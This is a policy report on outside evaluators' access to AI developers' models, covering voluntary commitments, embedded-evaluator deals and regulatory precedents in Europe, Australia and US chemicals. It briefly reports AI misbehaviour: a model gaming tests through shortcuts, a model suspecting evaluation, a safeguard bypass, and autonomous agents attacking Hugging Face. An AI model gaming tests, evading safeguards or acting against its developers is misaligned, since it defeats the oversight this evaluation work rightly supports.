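In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Two of the commitments involved outsiders. The companies promised to have both employees and outside testers attack their models to look for dangerous flaws (red-teaming). They also promised to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties. They said they intended to follow the commitments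 until regulations covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched 16 companies' own public documents, up to the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with about 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

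These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose points. This is especially likely for security, which companies have good reason not to describe in detail. The scores are an even weaker measure of how thorough outside testing was. External red-teaming is only one indicator, so a company that let in no outside testers could in principle have scored almost 97%. A company that hired a few contractors for a week could earn the same point as one that gave independent researchers months of access.

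The wording of the commitments also made some of them easy to keep. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that never caught up with the leaders might never have had to do anything. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor any of the promises. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report what they did, perhaps six months after signing.

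President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments remained in place. This is weak evidence that they were durable, because a company has little reason to withdraw a promise that nobody checks.

### How deep access went before the summer of 2026

Outside testers gained deeper access over the next two years. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo have been able to read reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate steps, when testing OpenAI's models since GPT-5. The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved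 which non-public information it could include in the public version. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

Some of the findings were unflattering. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but cut this to about six hours after discovering that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead OpenAI to retrain it or block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found a single attack method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had provided.

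OpenAI publicised all three findings itself, as examples of careful evaluation, and later signed new agreements with METR and Apollo. Its cooperation therefore survived a mild form of the first strain on voluntary access, an unflattering finding. The strain was mild because the findings described model faults that the company could promise to fix, and none showed that OpenAI had hidden a danger or broken its word.

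Government testers have had more trouble getting access. The UK institute, for example, got access to models late and only briefly. In the United States, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for a longer voluntary testing period, and the government shortened it after lobbying by other technology leaders.

### An attack by AI agents, and the pledges that followed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Apollo Research argued that outside testers could not have caught the problem by examining a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development.

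Anthropic pledged in September to admit independent evaluators with the access of an employee. On 12 September Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge for OpenAI, promising evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators, according to an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It set out five conditions for credible evaluations:

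1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. Developers should not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. A developer should have a limited time to seek redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
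4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for similar risk assessments. They should also be able to speak candidly with staff one to one.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them, and could request redactions. OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of a particular activity. They would check whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewarded models for deception.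 However, the company proposed only grey-box access for tests of its safeguards.

Apollo Research welcomed the developers' commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

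In an open letter a week later, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. They wrote that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and warned that this could have a chilling effect on employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

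The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A developer has to be able to act against leaks, or it would give outside evaluators less access. But evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. An evaluator with a desk at OpenAI will learn little from an engineer who thinks a candid answer could end their career. Clear rules about which conversations are allowed could protect both employees and the company's secrets.

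### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a study of how OpenAI monitors its models.
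- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the company's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

The Forum's conditions spell out what employee-like access could involve, so they are a useful yardstick for Altman's pledge. The November terms fall short of them on several points:

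| Point | The Forum's minimum conditions | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff contact | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | If employees who are not on a pre-approved list approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Internal messages | The same relevant systems as senior staff doing similar work | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system, according to the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx |
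| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguards | A defined subject for each organisation: one training run for METR's first assessment, and a handful of models and selected tests for Transluce |
| Duration | No minimum | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | Only to protect critical interests, through a time-limited process | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" |

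Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. They will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about such models. This is a serious restriction, because the main argument for embedded evaluators was that dangers can arise long before a company releases a model. Results can also be redacted for containing non-public information, a very broad ground that covers most of what an embedded evaluator sees.

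Apollo has somewhat better protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the company skipped a safety check, but the records Apollo can see don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

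Other terms are closer to what the Forum wanted. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined.

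Goodfire's role looks less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it would still have trouble meeting the Forum's first condition if the two companies do significant business together.

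OpenAI defended the terms in a statement for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It said that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. However, the Forum had proposed minimum conditions two months earlier, though its letter also said that far more work was needed. Some caution is reasonable, because a company's internal messages contain legal advice and personal matters unrelated to safety, and OpenAI had never run a programme like this before.

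### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about the scope of the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, he was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale, the safety group that Von Arx founded, wrote in a memo that OpenAI had given less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to test.

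OpenAI's November announcement supports Apollo's complaint to some extent. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), monitoring systems and researchers. One of the four claims Apollo was to assess is that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training could not establish that. But Chen was describing the initial access, so OpenAI could still widen it before the four months end. Apollo also knew the arrangement was limited when it signed. It had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

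Apollo was able to complain because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". This gave outsiders an early warning that a confidential agreement would have prevented. At Social Science One, by contrast, researchers used a faulty Facebook dataset for more than a year and a half before the error became known. Chen's reaction also shows why evaluators might hesitate to use such a right. Transluce, for example, hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not yet finalised the details with OpenAI. An organisation in that position has a reason to avoid a public quarrel, even if it would never change a finding.

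### Anthropic, and the developers that have not followed

Anthropic made the same kind of pledge and appears to have come closer to keeping it. Since October, a METR team has had employee-like access at Anthropic. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to develop models significantly faster, which raised concern that the leading companies were getting close to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own. Some people in the field called for new regulation in response.

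There is no public sign that Anthropic reduced METR's access in the month after the report. On 30 November Dario Amodei included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation, which suggests he did not regret admitting them. But the report's evidence that AI is accelerating research was not especially awkward for him, because it supports his argument, which he had been making since September, that companies should improve their models more slowly. A report that Anthropic had broken its own safety rules, or one that led a major customer to leave, would be a harder test of whether it will keep giving evaluators access.

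Other developers seem to have done less. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed embedded evaluators in September, but neither Google DeepMind nor xAI, which SpaceX now owns, appears to have announced an agreement by early December. Both companies had agreed in May to let the US government's testing centre examine models before release, so they accept some outside scrutiny. Meta does not appear to have announced an embedded evaluation either, and the Forum's letter did not cite its chief executive as a public supporter. Negotiations may be under way in private, and two or three months is not long to arrange access to a company's most sensitive systems, although Anthropic did it in about a month.

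### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The accord contained four commitments but no dates or announced penalties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force then met the companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December.

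By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance. In early December it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet the first deadline.

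The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments because it is fairly easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by a certain date. But a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and then give the auditor very little access. The commitments are still voluntary and set no date by which auditors must finish. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has also presented its embedded assessments as a way of honouring the accord. If the White House accepts one of the organisations carrying out those assessments as the external auditor, OpenAI might not have to do anything new to meet the December deadline.

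### Did the promises shrink, or did access grow?

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements because they gave outside testers much more access than was typical a year or two earlier, but he found that they fell short of what Altman had pledged in September.

Evaluators' access has grown, but not all of the growth came in November. Some developers had already given METR internal models and raw reasoning in February and March. OpenAI's main additions are on-site access, material from the training process and some contact with the people who did the work. Evaluators also gained a clearer right to describe what they could not see. Publication rights vary between evaluators. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models.

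The narrowing of OpenAI's offer is a worrying sign for whether voluntary access will last. In about two months, the company went from promising "employee-like access" to offering pre-approved contacts and a six-week assessment. Its chief executive did not change in that time, and the embedded evaluators had not yet published anything that could embarrass it. Having to write the terms down was enough to narrow them, so a damaging report could reduce access much further.

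A more charitable explanation is that Altman made his pledge before OpenAI's lawyers and security staff had worked out what it would involve. In that case the pilot is a cautious start, and access should widen as both sides gain experience. This explanation will look more plausible if Transluce gets broader and deeper access in 2027, as it and OpenAI intend. If Apollo's four months end with its scope still in dispute, the pilot will look more like a retreat from the pledge.

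Competition helped more than expected. In September, Anthropic's pledge seems to have prompted OpenAI to make its own within days, although pressure from rivals can also give a developer a reason to skip long evaluations. Rivalry may encourage companies to promise access more than to provide it, because a promise takes little effort.

Companies have kept their promises unevenly. In 2023 and 2024, their scores on the same set of commitments ranged from about 13% to 83.3%. By December 2026, one developer had provided something close to employee-like access, another had provided a narrower version, and several had announced nothing comparable. A voluntary system can work well at one company without assuring the public about the others, including those whose models may be just as dangerous.

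### What this record says about brokers

Embedded evaluators do not pass their access on to others, so their experience is only indirect evidence of whether a developer would keep supplying a broker. It shows that developers can let outsiders see unreleased models and training records, which they might have called impossible a few years ago. It also shows how strongly developers want to control who those outsiders are. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's embedded team. A broker would ask OpenAI to accept researchers chosen by someone else, and probably many more of them.

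AI Evaluator Forum treats embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers. No leading developer appears to have promised deep access through a broker. Embedded evaluation could make such a promise less likely, because both arrangements need time from the same few engineers and security staff, and a company that already hosts four organisations may feel that it has done enough.

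Brokers and embedded evaluators could also help each other. Transluce's plan to publish every request that OpenAI approves or declines would work equally well for a broker, and would make it easier to spot a developer that was gradually reducing access. Embedded evaluators could check whether the model a broker's researchers are studying is the same one the developer's customers use, which the researchers cannot easily see from outside.

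## Whether the threat of regulation keeps companies participating

The AI developers' pledges of 2023 and 2026 carried no legal penalty, so evidence of how companies behave when they expect a refusal to lead to a law has to come from other industries. In Europe, social media companies signed a voluntary code that they knew would become part of binding law. In Australia, a minister could force platforms to bargain with news publishers if the platforms made no deals of their own. In the United States, chemical companies volunteered safety data while the government had the power to order tests. Drug companies began sharing clinical trial data while European regulators were preparing rules on publishing it.

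### The European code that promised an access intermediary

The European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as standards that the industry agreed for itself. The European Commission found shortcomings and asked for a stronger version. Thirty-four organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, signed the new version in June 2022.

Two commitments in the Code of Conduct on Disinformation (*The Code*) concern researchers' access to data. Under Commitment 26, platforms provide automated access to public or anonymised data, and report how many researchers applied, how many they accepted and how long they took to respond. Commitment 27 was more ambitious. Platforms would develop, pay for and cooperate with what would effectively have been a broker, "an independent third-party body that can vet researchers and research proposals", and would share personal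 data with the researchers it approved.

The threat behind the code was the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law whose main duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. According to its preamble, the code was meant to become a formal code of conduct under that law. But each company chose which commitments to sign, could later drop any that were no longer "relevant, pertinent and practicable" if it gave reasons, and could leave altogether by notifying the other signatories.

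Work on the broker started slowly. EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, announced in May 2023 that sixteen people from platforms, universities and civil society had begun designing it. EU DisinfoLab (2022) had already noted that the text left unclear whether a platform would have to explain itself if it refused data for a project the broker had approved.

Twitter left the code that same month, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. EU officials replied that the DSA would bind it anyway. They were right, but that is also why the threat did little to keep Twitter in. The law would apply to companies whether or not they had signed the code, so Twitter took on almost no extra duties by leaving.

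The companies that stayed did not fully comply either. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) checked the first reports that five companies, including Twitter, filed under the code in early 2023. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* cites their work as evidence that compliance was partial, with significant gaps.

### What the platforms dropped in January 2025

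The conversion into a code of conduct gave the commitments more legal weight. Independent auditors would check each year whether the largest platforms had kept them, and a platform that received a negative finding would have a month to respond to the auditors' recommendations. Before the change took effect, the companies revised the lists of measures they had signed up to.

The table adds up the counts for each company's services, so a measure that Meta signed for both Facebook and Instagram counts twice. The overall totals come from Democracy Reporting International's brief, and the research figures come from its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025). The analysis doesn't list research measures for Microsoft's search engine Bing, so Bing's share is what remains after subtracting the other services.

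| Company | All measures, 2022 | All measures, 2025 | Change | Research measures, 2022 | Research measures, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 223 | 101 | −55% | 22 | 6 | −73% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% | 11 | 6 | −45% |
| Google | 216 | 155 | −28% | 21 | 13 | −38% |
| Meta | 292 | 253 | −13% | 28 | 14 | −50% |
| Total | 845 | 581 | −31% | 82 | 39 | −52% |

Every platform dropped Commitment 27. The broker therefore lost its promised funding and data before it was set up, although the working group had already made some progress.

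The companies gave few specific reasons. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures to help users, arguing that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International, which also signed the code, finds this argument weak because the code's measures are often more specific than the law. Still, a company might reasonably hesitate to be audited on promises it made when nobody was going to check them.

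A second explanation, that the DSA duplicated some commitments, fits Commitment 27 fairly well. The DSA has its own procedure for vetting researchers, run by public authorities, so the platforms could argue that a privately funded body had become unnecessary. But duplication can't explain the whole retreat, because measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%, more than any other category, and the DSA contains no comparable duty to work with them.

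Politics may also have contributed. Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States on 7 January, two weeks before the Commission published the revised lists. But Meta kept most of its European fact-checking measures, while Google and Microsoft dropped all of theirs. TikTok kept some on the condition that similar services did too, so one company's withdrawal could release another from its commitments.

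The Commission had little power to prevent any of this. Digital Journal quoted an EU official as saying "we cannot force them to stay" if Meta wanted to abandon its commitments. Under the DSA, refusing to take part in a code without a proper explanation can count against a platform, but the platform can argue that its own measures work just as well. The new code took effect on 1 July 2025 with Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok still listed as signatories. Two months later EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, complained in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms were abandoning commitments while still presenting themselves as signatories.

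### Australia's unused power to designate

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code is one of the clearest examples of a conditional mandate. Parliament passed it in February 2021 to make large platforms pay for news. As IPwars' *Australia's proposed Media bargaining incentive* (2026) explains, the duty to negotiate applied only to platforms the government designated. Before designating one, the treasurer had to consider whether it had already contributed significantly to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could therefore avoid the law by paying voluntarily.

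Platforms had reason to avoid designation. If a designated platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, each would have submitted a final offer, and an arbitration panel would normally have picked one of the two. A platform that offered very little would have risked having to pay the publisher's figure in full.

The threat worked quickly at first. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government softened the bill. Google and Facebook went on to sign deals worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, according to Bucy (2026), though the government never designated any company under the law.

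Facebook refused to make deals with SBS, a public broadcaster, or The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, but the treasurer still did not designate Facebook. The phrase "significant contribution" was vague enough that a platform could satisfy the government while turning away publishers it did not want to pay. The terms of the deals were also confidential, so the public could not see what each publisher received or how it spent the money.

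In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. It argued that people do not come to Facebook for news and political content, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Google renewed many of its deals.

Parliament had created the power to designate platforms for cases like Meta's refusal. But the duty applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could escape it by removing news from its services. It had already done this in Canada, where news remains unavailable on Instagram. The Australian government could have designated Meta anyway, but publishers might then have lost their Facebook audience as well as Meta's money. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* describes platforms' ability to avoid the code by removing news as one of its limitations.

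### A charge that platforms can reduce by making deals

The government announced a replacement, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024 and published a draft law in April 2026. The government planned to introduce the bill by 2 July, according to Associated Press' *Australia moves to tax Meta, Google and TikTok to fund newsrooms* (2026), but did not introduce it until August. The law took effect on 27 August, almost two and a half years after Meta's announcement.

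The new law charges every large platform and reduces the charge for those that make deals, so a minister no longer has to act first against a platform that refuses. It covers social media and search companies with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue, according to *News bargaining incentive*, a page from the Australian tax office (ATO). The draft set the charge at 2.25% of local revenue, as Chen and Kaye (2026) reported in *Australia to charge Big Tech companies 2% levy*. The final rate is 2.5%, according to the News Media Coalition's *Australia leads in forcing big tech to help fund the news sector*.

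Under the draft, each dollar a platform spent on deals with news businesses reduced the charge by $1.50 for larger businesses and $1.70 for small or medium ones. The charge would apply whether or not the platform carried news, as UTS Centre for Media Transition (2026) points out, so a platform could no longer avoid paying by removing news.

A platform that earns A$2 billion in Australia would owe A$45 million at the draft rate. It could cancel the whole charge by spending A$30 million on deals with large publishers, or about A$26.5 million on deals with small ones. Refusing would therefore cost at least 50% more than cooperating. Tax widens the gap because companies cannot deduct the charge from their taxable income. If they can deduct what they pay publishers, the A$30 million in deals would cost A$21 million after tax at Australia's 30% company rate.

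This is close to what Segerson and Wu recommended for farm pollution, where the penalty has to exceed the cost of cooperating or companies will gain by waiting. The law also applies from the 2025–26 financial year, which ended before the law took effect, so Parliament's delay alone could not spare a platform that year's charge. Meta still gained something from the delay, because it faced neither designation nor a charge for the period between its deals expiring and July 2025.

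The scheme's supporters hope it will raise little money. AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* quotes one who would judge it by the commercial agreements that follow, not by the charge collected. In early December 2026 the law was only three months old, too new to judge that way. It might also do little about AI companies' use of news. The Next Web's *Australia unveils a 2.25% levy on Meta, Google, and TikTok's local revenues* (2026) reports that the draft excluded services that offer only an AI chatbot.

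### The chemicals that nobody sponsored

The closest precedent for a duty that takes effect when companies don't participate is a US chemical-testing programme. In the 1990s the US government found that companies had published little about the hazards of even the most widely used industrial chemicals. According to Environmental Defense (2004), more than 90% of chemicals made or imported at a volume of at least a million pounds a year lacked some or all of the basic screening data.

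In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which covered 2,782 of these chemicals. A company could volunteer to "sponsor" a chemical. It would summarise the existing evidence, publish a plan for filling any gaps, run the necessary tests and submit complete data by the end of 2004.

The EPA threatened to order tests on any chemical left without a sponsor. Its *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) presented the voluntary programme and "potential rulemaking" as parts of a single initiative.

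Participation was high. By January 2004, companies had sponsored 1,916 of the chemicals on the original list, or 69%. The EPA had exempted some of the others, and companies had stopped making some in large quantities. Companies eventually sponsored about 88% of the chemicals that still needed a sponsor. EPA's *Voluntary Chemical Sponsorships* gives a larger total of more than 2,200, which probably includes chemicals that were not on the original list.

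The fullest assessment comes from Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense. In 2004 he called the programme as a whole "incredibly successful" while criticising companies that had stayed out, according to Environmental Defense's *10% Of High-Volume Chemicals Still Need Company Sponsors* (2004). But his *High Hopes, Low Marks* (2007) gave the industry a B+ for sponsoring chemicals, an F for submitting final data and a D overall.

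By July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, only 40% of the chemicals on the list had final data sets. More than a fifth of the sponsored chemicals lacked even a first submission. Companies proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required data items. They grouped over 80% of sponsored chemicals into categories, so that results for one chemical could stand in for another. Grouping can be good science, and it spares laboratory animals, but the EPA, Environmental Defense or both raised substantial concerns about most of the first submissions. Companies addressed many of these concerns in revisions.

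Denison also found that the quality of first submissions had declined considerably, especially over the previous 18 months. Companies may have left the hardest chemicals until last. They had also had time to see how slowly the EPA was dealing with unsponsored chemicals, known as orphans.

### Why the testing rules came so slowly

The first final rule, EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals* (2006), came almost eight years after the programme began and covered 17 chemicals. By Denison's count, rules applied to only 16 of the 265 orphans in July 2007, or 6%. The third rule, EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011), came in October 2011 and covered 15 chemicals. In January 2012 the EPA had proposed a rule for the final 45 orphans but had not yet issued it (Denison and Tracy, 2012).

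The main obstacle was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Before ordering a test, the EPA had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced a lot of it and substantial amounts could reach people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. But the EPA often had difficulty showing that a chemical might be dangerous without data from the test itself. In the law's first three decades, the EPA required tests for only about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use.

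The same problem affected the last 45 orphans. The EPA could make the necessary finding about exposure for 23 of them. For the other 22, it instead proposed a rule requiring companies to notify it before putting the chemicals to a significant new use. The rule would give the agency a chance to act before exposure increased, but the EPA proposed it more than a decade after companies had declined to sponsor these chemicals.

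The threat of regulation may have encouraged companies to participate even though the rules came slowly. Many companies joined in the early years, when they could not yet know how long a rule would take, and some may have feared one. But they also had their reputations to protect. Newer chemicals offer a rough comparison. By 2007, nearly 600 more had reached the million-pound threshold and were eligible for an industry-run successor programme, but companies sponsored only 40% of them. The weaker threat is one possible reason for the difference, although public attention had also faded.

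An AI law could easily repeat the EPA's problem. If a regulator had to show that a model was dangerous before requiring access to it, a developer that refused access would also be withholding the best evidence for requiring it. That is another reason to have the requirement triggered by a developer's refusal.

### Whether members of voluntary programmes do better

These cases cannot show what companies would have done without a threat. Statistical studies of self-regulation help, and several examine another chemical industry programme, Responsible Care. The industry's main trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt its codes on safety and pollution. But the association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", let companies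 assess their own progress and had expelled none for falling short.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, gave more weight to dangerous chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and branch of the industry would predict. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. In some models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.

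The effect of membership is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. If those that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to reduce, a useful programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this in data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins for all of its plants at once, so regulatory pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead it to join without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana. They used this pressure on a company's other plants to isolate the programme's effect on each plant. On average, they found no reduction in pollution relative to output, using the number of employees as a proxy for output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, about as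 much as the average plant cut in a year.

This is good evidence that promises without inspection or penalties can achieve very little. It doesn't show that a threatened law would fix the problem, because neither study compared Responsible Care with an otherwise similar programme that had legal backing. King and Lenox point to a possible contrast in nuclear power, where companies set up their own safety institute. It had a good reputation and the backing of a federal regulator, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". But there were far fewer nuclear companies than chemical companies, and they competed less, so enforcement may not have been the decisive difference.

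*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) comes closer to testing legal pressure itself. The study followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined when those that had promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. But they were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were less likely to follow through.

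Frequent inspection and an explicit threat may therefore have opposite effects. A threat can bring in companies that mainly want the regulator to leave them alone and that may do as little as possible once they have signed. This suggests that, under a conditional mandate, checking the quality of access matters at least as much as the penalty for refusing it. However, the facilities in the study already had to obey a detailed law that inspectors enforced, and AI developers face nothing comparable on researcher access.

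### How the threats lost their force

Legal authority alone did not make a threat believable. The EPA could order tests from the beginning, but companies could see that it rarely did. Australia's treasurer could designate a platform far more easily, and the threat of designation produced large payments within months. That threat stopped working on Meta once losing news seemed tolerable to the company. A company will probably take a threat seriously if officials can carry it out quickly and it has no easy way to escape. AI developers might escape a duty in a small country by withdrawing a model there, as Meta withdrew news from Canada, but they could not give up the United States or European Union market.

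In both the Australian and European cases, the arrangement held for roughly three years. Meta did not renew its Australian deals, and the four remaining platforms cut their European commitments 31 months after signing them. Twitter left the European code after only 11 months, probably more because it had changed owners than because of any change in the law. Three years is a short time for research that follows a series of models, and Australia took almost another three years to replace its failed threat.

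Companies can also cut back when regulation is about to take effect. In the European case, the law arrived on schedule, and companies cut their promises because those promises were about to become enforceable. A government that plans to turn voluntary access to AI models into a legal duty should expect developers to do the same just before the change. It could set the minimum terms in the law itself, or base them on what a developer provided a year earlier, so that last-minute cuts would not count.

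In all three cases, companies more often reduced their participation than openly refused it. Platforms remained signatories after dropping the research broker, Facebook paid some publishers and turned others away, and chemical companies sponsored substances but then submitted little or nothing on them. Officials could easily count signatures, deals and sponsors, but outside groups had to establish how much the companies were providing.

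Australia's new charge partly solves this problem because it depends on how much a platform spends, not on whether it has signed an agreement. Researcher access is harder to measure. Counting completed projects would favour small, harmless studies, and counting the developer's spending would reward waste. The intermediary could instead credit the developer for each project according to the depth of access it needed, but only after the researchers confirmed that they had received that access. A developer that offered shallow access to hundreds of people would still owe most of the charge.

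## What Europe's legal duty to give researchers data has delivered

In January 2025, social media companies dropped their promise to fund a European research broker. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share data with researchers. The duty to share public data took effect in August 2023. A separate procedure for non-public data opened in October 2025, but regulators had not approved any applications under it by mid-September 2026.

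### Asking the platform for public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone using the platform could see, such as public posts and the number of likes on them. Researchers apply to the platform without an intermediary. They can work at a university or a nonprofit, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and request only the data they need.

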